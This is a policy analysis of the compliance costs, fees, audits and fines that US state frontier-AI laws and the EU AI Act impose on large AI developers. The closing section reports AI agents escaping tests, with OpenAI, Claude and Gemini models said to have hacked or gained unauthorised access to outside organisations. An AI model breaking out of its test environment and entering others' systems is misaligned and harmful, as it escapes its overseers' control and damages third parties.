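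California appears to have left SB 53 unchanged in 2026, although OpenAI asked in August for a version that would also cover models still in training. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) surveys bills on subjects ranging from employment and advertising to chatbots. The most relevant new laws are SB 813 and AB 1405, which WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as a state-recognised framework for auditing AI. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), they set criteria for independent verification organisations and create a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits needed to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require an audit, so the registry adds no cost for now. It would affect compliance costs if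 the legislature restored the audit requirement it dropped in 2025.

The next scheduled chance to change SB 53 is on 1 January 2027, when the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can adopt its recommendations, and the department does not have to review the penalty cap.

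## New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version on 19 December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her view, that version "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

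The rewrite brought the act close to California's law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators removed a yearly independent audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and a section protecting whistleblowers. Large frontier developers must now produce the same framework, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use assessments for New York as for California. New York adds a shorter deadline for incident reports, a registration requirement, a fee, and an office that can write further rules.

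### The deadline and the disclosure statement

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the text of the act, S. 8828, on the New York State Senate website, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Because of the second trigger, a lab cannot gain time by delaying its determination.

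The incident report is short. It gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Developers may amend it later. The expense comes from having to decide within three days, which may include a weekend, whether a strange event meets the definition while the engineers who understand it are still investigating. A lab therefore needs a lawyer and a safety researcher on call, and a rule about who makes the decision. New York uses the same definition of an incident as California's SB 53, so the escape of two OpenAI models in July 2026, which did not trigger SB 53, would probably not have triggered New York's law either.

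The disclosure statement is a registration form that lists the developer's names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more, or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded one lists only owners of 50% or more. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the information materially changes.

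A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current statement and has paid its fee. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not make developers pass a safety test before they register. The new office can, after a hearing, fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing or for leaving false information uncorrected. A full year without a statement would cost $365,000, or about three minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

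The state may be able to seek more than the daily penalty. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) counts a missing disclosure statement among the failures for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million. The act's text supports this reading, because the larger penalty covers any document the act requires, and the daily penalty applies in addition to other liabilities. Either way, filing takes a few days of a lawyer's time, so a lab seems to have little reason to refuse.

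### The fee and the office it pays for

The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) is part of the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. Large frontier developers fund it through "pro rata shares" that cover all direct and indirect costs of administering the act. New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the codified section on the fee, gives no amount or formula and does not specify whether the department should divide the costs equally, by revenue or in some other way.

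The New York Department of Financial Services told legislators in testimony that assessments on the companies it regulates already pay for its entire budget. It spreads its other costs over more than 3,000 financial institutions, but perhaps five to ten companies will share the cost of DIGIT.

No estimate of the fee seems to exist, but the number of staff gives a rough idea of its size. DIGIT was very small in its first months. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that the office's first full-time employee would be its deputy director, Marc Gilman. California budgeted about $300,000 a year for each SB 53 position. At that rate, an office of five to twenty people would cost $1.5 million to $6 million a year. If five to ten developers split that equally, each would owe between $150,000 and $1.2 million a year.

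If the department divided a $6 million budget among only Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in proportion to their 2025 revenue, Alphabet would pay 65%, or $3.9 million, and Anthropic 0.7%, or about $44,000. Equal shares would be hardest on a developer that had just crossed the $500 million revenue threshold. A one-fifth share, $1.2 million, would be 0.24% of its revenue and would exceed the maximum fine for a first violation. Under either method, the fee doesn't depend on how much computing a lab uses, so it is a fixed cost like the paperwork.

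Lawyers disagree about the penalty for paying assessments late. Davis Polk (2026) says the $1,000 daily penalty also covers late payment, but the statute imposes it only for missing or false statements. For unpaid fees, the office can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed". Davis Wright Tremaine takes this to mean that the state recovers the debt. If the amount were added to the debt, the developer would owe twice as much.

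DIGIT can also adopt rules to carry out the act, while California gave no agency that power. It may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to report what they did after an incident or to send it their frameworks directly. Rules must go through public notice and comment, as Davis Polk notes. The department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it may seek a similar leading role in AI. Each new rule could raise developers' costs by adding work, and could also raise the fee if DIGIT needed more staff to read what it received.

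This power probably covers only paperwork, since the act's examples all concern information and the legislature deleted the one provision that could have stopped a release. Limits on training would need a new law, which two legislators have proposed. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes their bill, introduced at the end of October 2026, for companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years. These companies would submit to state-licensed examiners and report quarterly on how far they had automated their research. Unlike anything in the existing act, the bill would act directly on scaling decisions, by letting DIGIT limit the computing these companies used for training and automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk.

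### Rinehart's estimate in hours

The only published estimate of the RAISE Act's compliance burden comes from a critic of the bill. In June 2025, Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, gave the bill to several leading language models and asked them how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He equated the first-year figure with roughly one full-time employee.

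He used a method similar to the one in his March 2025 article, in which three chatbots estimated the work required by the Commerce Department's proposed survey of large-model developers. The department estimated 333 hours per company, while ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

The estimate of 333 hours per company is a minimum, because the department expected "between zero and 15 companies" to be covered. If only five had to answer, its total of 5,000 hours would come to 1,000 each, close to the lower end of Rinehart's range for New York. Trade associations had called the 5,000-hour total much too low, and the survey's follow-up questions, which companies had 30 days to answer, may have added work that was hard to predict.

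The table converts the hours into dollars at two rates. The lower rate, $100.61 an hour, is the wage the California economists used for lawyers. The higher rate, $500 an hour, is closer to what a frontier lab would pay for senior staff or an outside law firm.

| Estimate | Hours per company | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $500 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act draft, first year (language models) | 1,070–2,810 | $108,000–$283,000 | $535,000–$1.4 million |
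| RAISE Act draft, each later year (language models) | 280–1,600 | $28,000–$161,000 | $140,000–$800,000 |
| Federal survey (Commerce Department, 15 companies) | 333 | $34,000 | $167,000 |
| Federal survey, first year (language models) | 280–1,140 | $28,000–$115,000 | $140,000–$570,000 |

At the higher rate of $500 an hour, the payments executive's guess of $570,000 to $815,500 a year implies 1,140 to 1,631 hours a year, which makes this industry objection look less extreme. The low end matches Claude's answer.

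There are good reasons to distrust the models' estimates for New York, which are based on the bill as it stood in June 2025 rather than the act that Hochul signed in March 2026. The bill required a yearly audit, detailed testing records kept for five years, and whistleblower protections, all of which the legislature later removed. It lacked the final act's requirements for a transparency report for each model, quarterly summaries and a disclosure statement. The audit was probably the most expensive item, so the estimates are more likely too high than too low for the final act.

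The method has its own weaknesses. No lab had complied with such a law, so the models had no records of the work and could only produce plausible numbers. The highest estimate for later years is almost six times the lowest. Even agreement between models would be weak evidence, since developers train them on much of the same text. It is also unclear whether the hours include work that a lab would do anyway, which matters most for incremental cost.

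Rinehart's earlier test shows how hard it is to check such answers. California's economists had estimated 120 hours for the first year of a privacy risk-assessment rule. Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. Rinehart took the higher answers as a sign that officials underestimate costs, but the same gap would appear if the models overestimated them, and he had no records of actual compliance to settle the question. He called all the estimates "heroic" and the models' answers a "gut check".

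Official figures also deserve some suspicion. He cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, the federal government's auditor, of 200 federal paperwork estimates. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Even so, the estimate is useful as a high figure from someone who wanted to show the bill was burdensome. At $500 an hour, the highest answer comes to $1.4 million, which Anthropic earns in about 11 minutes. Ten times as many hours would cost $14 million, or at most 1.4% of the cost of a frontier training run.

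### Fines and enforcement

New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These caps are a tenth of those in the version of the act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025. As in California, the penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and they cover the same failures. Private individuals cannot sue under the act.

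The act does not define a "subsequent" violation. For a lab that releases eight models in a year without transparency reports, the maximum penalty is $22 million if the first failure counts as the first violation and the other seven as subsequent ones. If the higher cap applies only to failures that follow an earlier court judgment, the maximum is $8 million, the same as in California. Anthropic would earn $22 million in about three hours and $8 million in about one hour.

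Enforcement may be more likely in New York than these small sums suggest. On 17 November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations of the act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Cristy Phillips, formerly of the office's Economic Justice Division, will lead it. DIGIT had opened its registration portal a week earlier. A specialised team and a regulator that already receives the documents should both make it more likely that someone notices a violation, though neither had brought a case before the act took effect.

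A single failure can also break several laws. A lab that omits one transparency report for a model it sells nationwide could owe up to $1 million to California and up to $1 million or $3 million to New York. The New York act does not reduce its fine when another state has already imposed one.

### A second state law, and a third

The extra cost of a second law depends on how much of it is new. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports in the two states as identical, and Cooley considers it feasible to run a single compliance programme for both laws. A lab can publish one framework and one system card per model, and do the extra work New York requires.

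That work can be estimated on the same basis as California's. Checking existing documents against the New York text might take 20 to 60 hours, setting up the 72-hour procedure 60 to 200, preparing the disclosure statement 20 to 60, sending the quarterly summaries to a second agency 20 to 60, and following DIGIT's rulemaking 40 to 120. These assumed figures total 160 to 500 hours, about an eighth of what SB 53 adds. At $300 to $600 an hour, the work costs $48,000 to $300,000, so the fee is likely to cost more than the staff time.

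Illinois has a third law of this kind, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in early July 2026. It uses the same definitions and revenue threshold, and its penalties match New York's. From 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement every year and pay a pro rata fee. The framework and the audit become mandatory in 2028.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that existing compliance programmes will need "only modest adjustments" to meet the duties that the three states share, but the audit is not one of those duties. Each year an independent auditor with experience in frontier model safety must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish the report, with redactions, within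 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins warn that few firms will qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and safety researchers may lack auditing experience. That shortage could raise the price of audits.

There appears to be no published figure for the cost of such an audit. Four to eight auditors working full-time for six to twelve weeks at $300 to $600 an hour would charge roughly $290,000 to $2.3 million. Another 300 to 1,000 hours of work by the lab's own staff, preparing documents and answering questions, would bring the total to between $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The table combines these assumptions and uses the same range of fees for both states.

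| Added cost per large developer | New York, first year | Illinois, first full year (2028) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 160–500 hours, or $48,000–$300,000 | 100–300 hours, or $30,000–$180,000 |
| Share of the regulator's costs | $150,000–$1.2 million | $150,000–$1.2 million |
| Independent audit | Not required | $0.4–2.9 million |
| Total | $0.2–1.5 million | $0.6–4.3 million |

The third law therefore costs more than the second, almost entirely because of the audit. Including California's $0.4 million to $2.3 million, the three laws together add $1.2 million to $8.1 million a year. The top of that range is about an hour of Anthropic's revenue. Ten more copies of New York's law, each with its own office and fee, would add $2 million to $15 million in their first year, which is less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average four hours of the third quarter of 2026.

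If a published audit report showed that a lab had departed from its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York would learn of a possible violation of their own laws without investigating first.

Law firms have called the combined effect of the three states' laws both an emerging patchwork (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026) and a de facto national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). So far the second description fits better, because a lab can satisfy most of the duties by following the strictest version everywhere. For example, it can report every incident to all three states within 72 hours, even though California allows longer. DIGIT's rulemaking is the most likely source of conflicting requirements, because it can change New York's rules without waiting for the other states.

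### What federal preemption would change

Federal preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California acts could be prime targets. Cooley points out that both acts remain in force despite the order until Congress or the courts act. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation".

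The most specific proposal on preemption came in June 2026 from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the bill would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In mid-September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon.

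If Congress passed such a law, a court might still have to decide how much of the RAISE Act it displaced. A framework for assessing a model before release arguably targets development, but a duty to report an incident after release may not.

Preemption would change a lab's budget only slightly. It would remove the state fees, the duplicate filings and the Illinois audit, which together cost an estimated $0.8 million to $5.8 million a year. The lab would still have to write a framework and publish its assessments if federal law required them, and a federal agency might charge its own fee. The lab would save the full $1.2 million to $8.1 million only if there were no federal replacement and it stopped doing the work.

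Under New York's act, DIGIT may accept a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer would then file the federal report and send New York a copy. Davis Polk found that no such federal standard existed when the amended act was signed. Illinois has a similar provision, but it also requires the federal standard to include audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

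Preemption would matter far more for laws that states have not yet passed than for existing ones. A three-year ban on state laws about AI development would probably block the computing limits in RAISE Act 2.0, and those limits could cost a lab much more than any fee or audit. Labs that lobby for preemption therefore have more to gain from preventing the limits than from avoiding current paperwork.

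## The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Act requires documents and incident reports similar to those under the state laws. Unlike those laws, it sets a maximum fine that grows with the company's revenue and lets the Commission ask a lab to withdraw a model from the European market, both of which could affect a lab's budget. The Act also requires more work, because developers of the most capable models must test them for serious risks and reduce any they find.

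### Duties for every model and for the largest ones

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. The working threshold for this category is 10^23 training operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Under the Act, the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market is its "provider".

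Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation for regulators, give the companies that build on their models the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models can skip the first two requirements, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to things like public health or safety, once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 also requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack.

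The 10^25 threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the EU has no revenue test, so a start-up that trained such a model would have the same duties as Google. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025, although the experts who drafted the EU's guidance had aimed for 5 to 15 providers. The gap is smaller than it looks because one provider can have several models. The Commission can change the threshold, but its exact level makes no difference to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose leading models are far above it.

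### How the Code of Practice turns duties into tasks

The Act is vague about what a provider must do to "assess and mitigate" a risk, so the European Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. Providers can choose to sign the Code and follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign must persuade the Commission some other way. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. Meta is not listed, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

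Two of the three chapters apply to all general-purpose models and consist mostly of paperwork. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the measures in each. Under the Transparency chapter, a provider fills in a standard form on the model's design, training data, computing and energy use. It keeps the form up to date for ten years and answers requests from companies that build on the model within 14 days. Under the Copyright chapter, a provider writes a copyright policy, makes its web crawlers obey machine-readable refusals, and handles complaints from rights holders. Besides taking staff time, obeying refusals can reduce the amount of text the crawlers collect.

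The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A lab writes a framework, as in California, and gives an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, it lists possible risks, measures them and compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. It may release the model if the risks are acceptable; otherwise, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The lab explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, due at release or shortly afterwards. Deadlines for reporting incidents are short, such as two days for one that affects critical infrastructure.

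The writing is the cheap part. Four other tasks are likely to cost the most:

- **Evaluation.** The lab must test for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Besides automated benchmarks, the methods include human uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. These need recruits, expert supervision and weeks of work.
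- **Outside evaluators.** After release, the lab must give enough independent researchers free access to its most advanced versions, including ones with few safety restrictions. Some models also need an external evaluation before release.
- **Security.** The lab must protect unreleased model weights both digitally and physically.
- **Monitoring after release.** The lab collects user feedback, tracks misuse and updates its assessment as the model's abilities or uses change.

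Assessments differ on how much of this is new. CSET judged in 2025 that the chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices", and cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism. Prović, who works at the AI Office, describes the framework as close to what OpenAI and Anthropic had already written, but with more specific requirements, such as risk thresholds fixed in advance. They may both be right, because the leading labs are familiar with the documents, but the range of tests and the access for outsiders go further than many of them went voluntarily. The added compliance cost is therefore higher in the EU than in California, where the lab chooses its own tests.

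The chapter could also delay a release, which the state laws are unlikely to do. A signatory must confirm its first framework at least two weeks before launch, and it may not release a model until it has judged the risks acceptable. If Anthropic makes 15% of its sales in the EU, a share assumed here for illustration, the earlier example of a delay costing $18 million a day would fall to $2.7 million a day if the lab held back the model only in Europe, or about $38 million over two weeks. A lab that starts the assessment early may avoid any delay. The rule is meant to delay a release if the tests find a serious problem.

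### The Future Society's estimate

The most detailed public estimate of these costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. EU negotiators were then approaching their final round of talks. The estimate draws on public data, interviews with experts at AI companies and evaluation organisations, and costs in other regulated industries. It covers one model at a time and has three parts.

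The first part is internal evaluation. The Future Society assumed that a lab would need five full-time staff, in addition to its existing testers, for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations. Three would be operations and legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on €424,906, the highest salary it found in a relevant Anthropic job advertisement. Three months' pay for all five is about €362,500. The Future Society also assumed that testing takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in training operations, which gives 5.33 months and €644,000 at 10^26 operations.

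The Future Society estimated that external evaluation costs €410,000 for a model trained with 10^26 operations. The estimate includes 30 expert-days of work over three months at $3,000 a day, help from one and a half of the lab's own staff, and a flat €30,000 fee charged by the evaluating organisation. These come to about €216,000, which The Future Society multiplied by 1.9 because it assumed that such an advanced model would have a 90% chance of failing the first evaluation and needing another.

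The remaining €360,000 pays for technical documentation and a quality management system, the written procedures a company uses to check its own compliance. This figure comes from the Commission's 2021 estimates for a different kind of AI system and is the same for every model size.

The table gives the results, followed by what the published percentages would become if the true cost were ten or fifty times higher.

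| Per model | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1.41 million |
| Investment in the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1.99 billion |
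| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |
| Share if compliance costs ten times as much | 13% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Share if compliance costs fifty times as much | 67% | 21% | 3.5% |

The estimate is seriously limited because it was based on Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which the final Act replaced with Articles 53 and 55. The Future Society chose the draft because it was the strictest version under negotiation, and called the result an upper bound. But the estimate left out the cost of reporting incidents, securing model weights and monitoring a model after release, all of which the final rules require. It also left out any cost of delay. The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to find that they would be cheap, although most of its assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a likely second evaluation, raise the estimate.

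The €1.99 billion investment figure is also high for a single model, because about 97% of it is the purchase price of chips and other hardware that a lab will use again for later models. If this model used up a tenth of the hardware's working life, the investment would be about €244 million, and compliance would be about 0.6% of that.

For a leading lab in 2026, a better comparison is the $1 billion to $3 billion estimated earlier for one frontier training run. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, €1.41 million is $1.6 million, or 0.05% to 0.16% of the cost of a run. Ten times as much, $16 million, is 0.5% to 1.6% of a run and would pay 33 researchers for a year at the salary above. That seems a plausible budget for the Code's full range of evaluations. Fifty times as much, $81 million, is 2.7% to 8.1% of a run and would pay about 166 researchers to study a single model for a year. A lab probably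 could not spend that much on evaluation alone, but it could if the figure had to include a major security upgrade.

Even the fifty-fold figure of $81 million per model looks small against a year's budget. If Anthropic released eight models a year, as assumed for California, it would spend about $650 million, or 1.6% of its annual computing expense at the third-quarter rate. Without the fifty-fold multiplication, it would spend $13 million, or 0.03%.

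Compliance would add proportionally more to smaller developers' costs. Tenfold compliance costs would add 4.2% to the investment in a model at 10^25 operations, and fifty-fold costs would add 21%. Computing has become much cheaper since 2023, so a model of that size now needs a smaller investment, and compliance takes a larger share of it. The 67% in the first column would not normally apply, because a model at 10^24 operations is normally below the systemic-risk threshold and needs neither kind of evaluation.

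### The €400,000 and 17% figures

No newer public estimate for models with systemic risk seems to exist. Critics of the Act often instead quote two older figures that do not concern general-purpose models: a compliance cost of €400,000 and an added cost equal to 17% of investment.

The €400,000 comes from a 2021 paper by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the Commission's proposal. It was the upper estimate for a small company with €10 million in turnover that offers a high-risk AI system, such as software that sorts job applicants or scores borrowers. Most of it was the cost of setting up a quality management system, which the Commission had estimated at up to about €330,000. The Future Society used the same number for its documentation estimate.

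The 17% comes from a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, helped prepare for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Its researchers later explained that the figure applied only to high-risk systems at companies that were not already doing any of the required work. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules on general-purpose models, so neither figure could have included the cost of complying with them. At a frontier lab, 17% of a $1 billion training run would be $170 million, about a hundred times The Future Society's estimate.

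### Fines linked to turnover

*Article 101* of the Act lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (revenue) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine providers that intentionally or negligently break their duties under the Act, refuse information or supply misleading information, ignore a measure the Commission requested, or deny the Commission access to a model.

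The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with less than €500 million in annual revenue, which is more than 3% of their revenue. Anthropic's 2024 revenue was $386 million, so its maximum would have been about $17 million, or 4.5%. For larger companies, the maximum is 3% of the previous year's revenue, or about 11 days' worth.

| Company | Revenue | Maximum fine at 3% | Equivalent in frontier training runs |
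|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.6 billion (2025) | $138 million | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Anthropic | About $50 billion (2026, projected) | $1.5 billion | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| OpenAI | About $13 billion (2025) | $390 million | 0.13 to 0.4 |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $403 billion (2025) | $12.1 billion | 4 to 12 |
| Meta | About $201 billion (2025) | $6.0 billion | 2 to 6 |

The 2026 projection for Anthropic assumes that its fourth-quarter revenue equals its third-quarter revenue. The two Anthropic rows differ by a factor of more than ten, so the maximum fine depends heavily on which year counts. Article 101 does not specify whether the "preceding" year is the year before the decision or the year before the offence. In EU competition law, it is the year before the decision. On that reading, the first fines will be based on 2026 revenue at the earliest, because the Commission must first send the company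 its preliminary findings and hear its reply. OpenAI's maximum would probably rise as well.

Anthropic's maximum fine of $1.5 billion equals about 14 days of its computing costs at the third-quarter rate, and is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. Alphabet's maximum is 13% of its 2025 capital spending, and Meta's is 8%. Alphabet and Meta have far higher maximums than Anthropic or OpenAI because most of their revenue comes from advertising, which has little to do with how they train their models. The maximum fine therefore does little to make a larger model more expensive than a smaller one for Alphabet or Meta. It has more of this effect for Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn their revenue mainly from models.

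The Alphabet and Meta rows also assume that the whole group's revenue counts, which the Act leaves in some doubt. Article 99, which covers fines for other offences, refers to the turnover of an "undertaking" (Hannes Snellman, *CHAPTER XII*), which in EU competition law can include a parent company and its subsidiaries. Article 101 refers to the turnover of the provider, which the Act defines as a person, company or public body. A company could argue that only the revenue of the legal entity that provides the model counts. If that entity were a subsidiary with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $60 million rather than $12.1 billion.

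The Commission has a good argument for basing fines on the whole group's turnover. Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", and a fine that a group could shrink by moving its model business into a small subsidiary would not be dissuasive. But courts usually read penalty rules narrowly, and the difference in wording between two articles so close together looks deliberate. The Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, which sets the procedure for fines, does not settle the question. It matters less for Anthropic and OpenAI, since neither belongs to a larger business group with a separate main source of revenue.

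When it sets a fine, the Commission must consider how serious the offence was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the provider made under the Code. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives companies at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission has five years from the end of an offence to impose a fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. A lab that breaks the rules in 2026 could receive the fine in the 2030s, when its revenue in the preceding year might be many times larger.

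### Losing the European market

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict sales of a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". No state has this power under SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The Commission may also ask for safeguards, but only after its own evaluation of the model has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, a condition the text does not attach to withdrawal. The AI Office may talk to the provider before a request is made, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the case.

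The Commission's implementing regulation allows it to order interim measures before it opens proceedings if there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious harm. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

The cost of such an order depends on how much a lab sells in the EU. If the share is 15%, as assumed above, Anthropic earns about $28 million a day there at the third-quarter rate. Losing all of that revenue for 55 days would cost as much as the $1.5 billion maximum fine. If the fine were based on 2025 revenue, five days of lost sales would equal the maximum. The loss would last as long as the order, and rivals would sign up the customers while it was in force.

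An order covering one model would cost much less, because some customers would switch to the lab's other models. If a lab lost a tenth of its European sales, its losses would take about a year and a half to match the maximum fine. The ability to switch models also makes such orders weaker as a safety measure. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a provider can claim to have fixed the problem, or shut down the model and use a different one.

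A lab could also refuse a request under Article 93, though none has yet done so. Refusal is itself an offence, with the same 3% ceiling on fines. A lab that makes 15% of its revenue in the EU would, on paper, lose less by paying the maximum fine once than by leaving the market for a year. But the Commission could probably fine a continuing refusal again, and banks and government departments would hesitate to keep using a model that the regulator wanted withdrawn.

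A lasting ban would be more likely than a fine to affect how much a lab spends on computing, because a more successful model would lose more sales. In the earlier example of a $5 billion and a $10 billion programme, losing 15% of sales would cut profits to $1.8 billion and $1.9 billion respectively. The larger programme's lead in profit would shrink from $1 billion to $100 million, compared with $820 million after a fine of 3% of revenue. A slightly larger loss of sales would make the smaller programme more profitable.

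That example assumes the lab is certain of the ban when it plans the model, which is far from the case today. The Commission has never withdrawn a general-purpose model, and it has reasons not to, since European businesses would lose tools that their competitors abroad could still use. A withdrawal also would not stop the lab from training its next model or selling the banned one elsewhere.

A lab's European profits also limit what the Act can cost it, because a lab that found the rules too expensive could keep its models out of the EU, as some have threatened to do. CSET thinks labs are unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions just to avoid the rules, because training costs too much. A lab that stays in the EU will therefore usually test the same model it sells everywhere else and spread the cost of the tests over its worldwide sales.

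### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The first likely enforcement cases concern AI agents that escaped from tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, according to Soares.

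OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the office's requests to advanced AI providers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. She did not name the companies.

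Reports differ on whether this already amounts to an investigation. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both labs. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the two companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against either company, and any fine was a long way off.

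A misleading or incomplete answer to the requests would still be an offence, whatever the Commission concludes about the hacks, and it would be easier to prove than a failure to manage systemic risk. OpenAI may also have a problem with an earlier incident, an escape in May that involved RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares reports that, according to the Commission, the company did not file a required report about it.

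The timing may help the companies, because OpenAI's escapes in May and July took place before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. The duties had applied to new models for a year by then, but a lab could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before the penalty existed. That argument would be weaker against a failure that continued afterwards, such as a report still missing in September.

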